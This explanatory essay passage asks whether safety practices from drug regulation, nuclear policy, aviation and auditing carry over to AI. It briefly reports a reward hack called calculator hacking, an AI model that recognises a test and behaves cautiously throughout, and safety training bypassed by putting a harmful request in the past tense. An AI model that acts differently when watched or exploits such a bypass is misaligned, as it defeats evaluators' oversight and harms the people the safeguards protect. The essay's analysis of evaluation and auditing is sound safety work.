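AI developers can also look for some dangers before anyone gets hurt. American drug makers could sell a medicine without government approval until after 1937, when a drug called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in AI models that developers then fixed before release. Williams and colleagues calculate that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common and mostly harmless, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a dangerous fault.

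AI developers can borrow methods that took other industries decades to develop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for instance, draws on established auditing practice and asks evaluators to test specific claims by the developer. This should save time if the method suits the new problem.

### Do the comparisons mislead?

Critics doubt that lessons from other industries apply to AI. Most of the written debate concerns nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and summarised the critics' objections. They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one. They also argue that software is harder to detect than a weapons programme, that private companies do much of the AI research, that experts disagree more about the risks of AI, and that the technology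 changes quickly and unpredictably.

Safety methods in aviation and chemical plants mostly assume that nothing is trying to defeat them. A valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but if an AI model recognises a test and decides to act cautiously throughout, Kaur explains, its answers all reflect that one decision. Another thousand clean answers would then add little evidence beyond the first few. A chemical company can also estimate how often a pump will fail, but someone misusing an AI model will keep searching for a request that works. Researchers have got past some safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

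Borrowing a safety method that doesn't suit AI could be worse than doing nothing if it makes people feel safe. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of surgical checklists, but the checklists had little measurable benefit. AI companies could likewise fill in every form without becoming much safer.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which policies are likely to fail, including nuclear policies that wouldn't work for AI.

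Institutions also seem to transfer better than techniques. A risk ratio makes sense only for aircraft, but an investigator's independence from the company is useful in any industry. Some institutions were designed to deal with deception. Financial auditors distinguish mistakes from fraud, and companies hire security testers to think like attackers. Auditing and security testing are probably better precedents than HAZOP for dealing with misuse or a deceptive AI model.

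Independent inspectors still need a way to tell good work from bad, which the FAA's inspectors lacked when they had to approve CRM courses.
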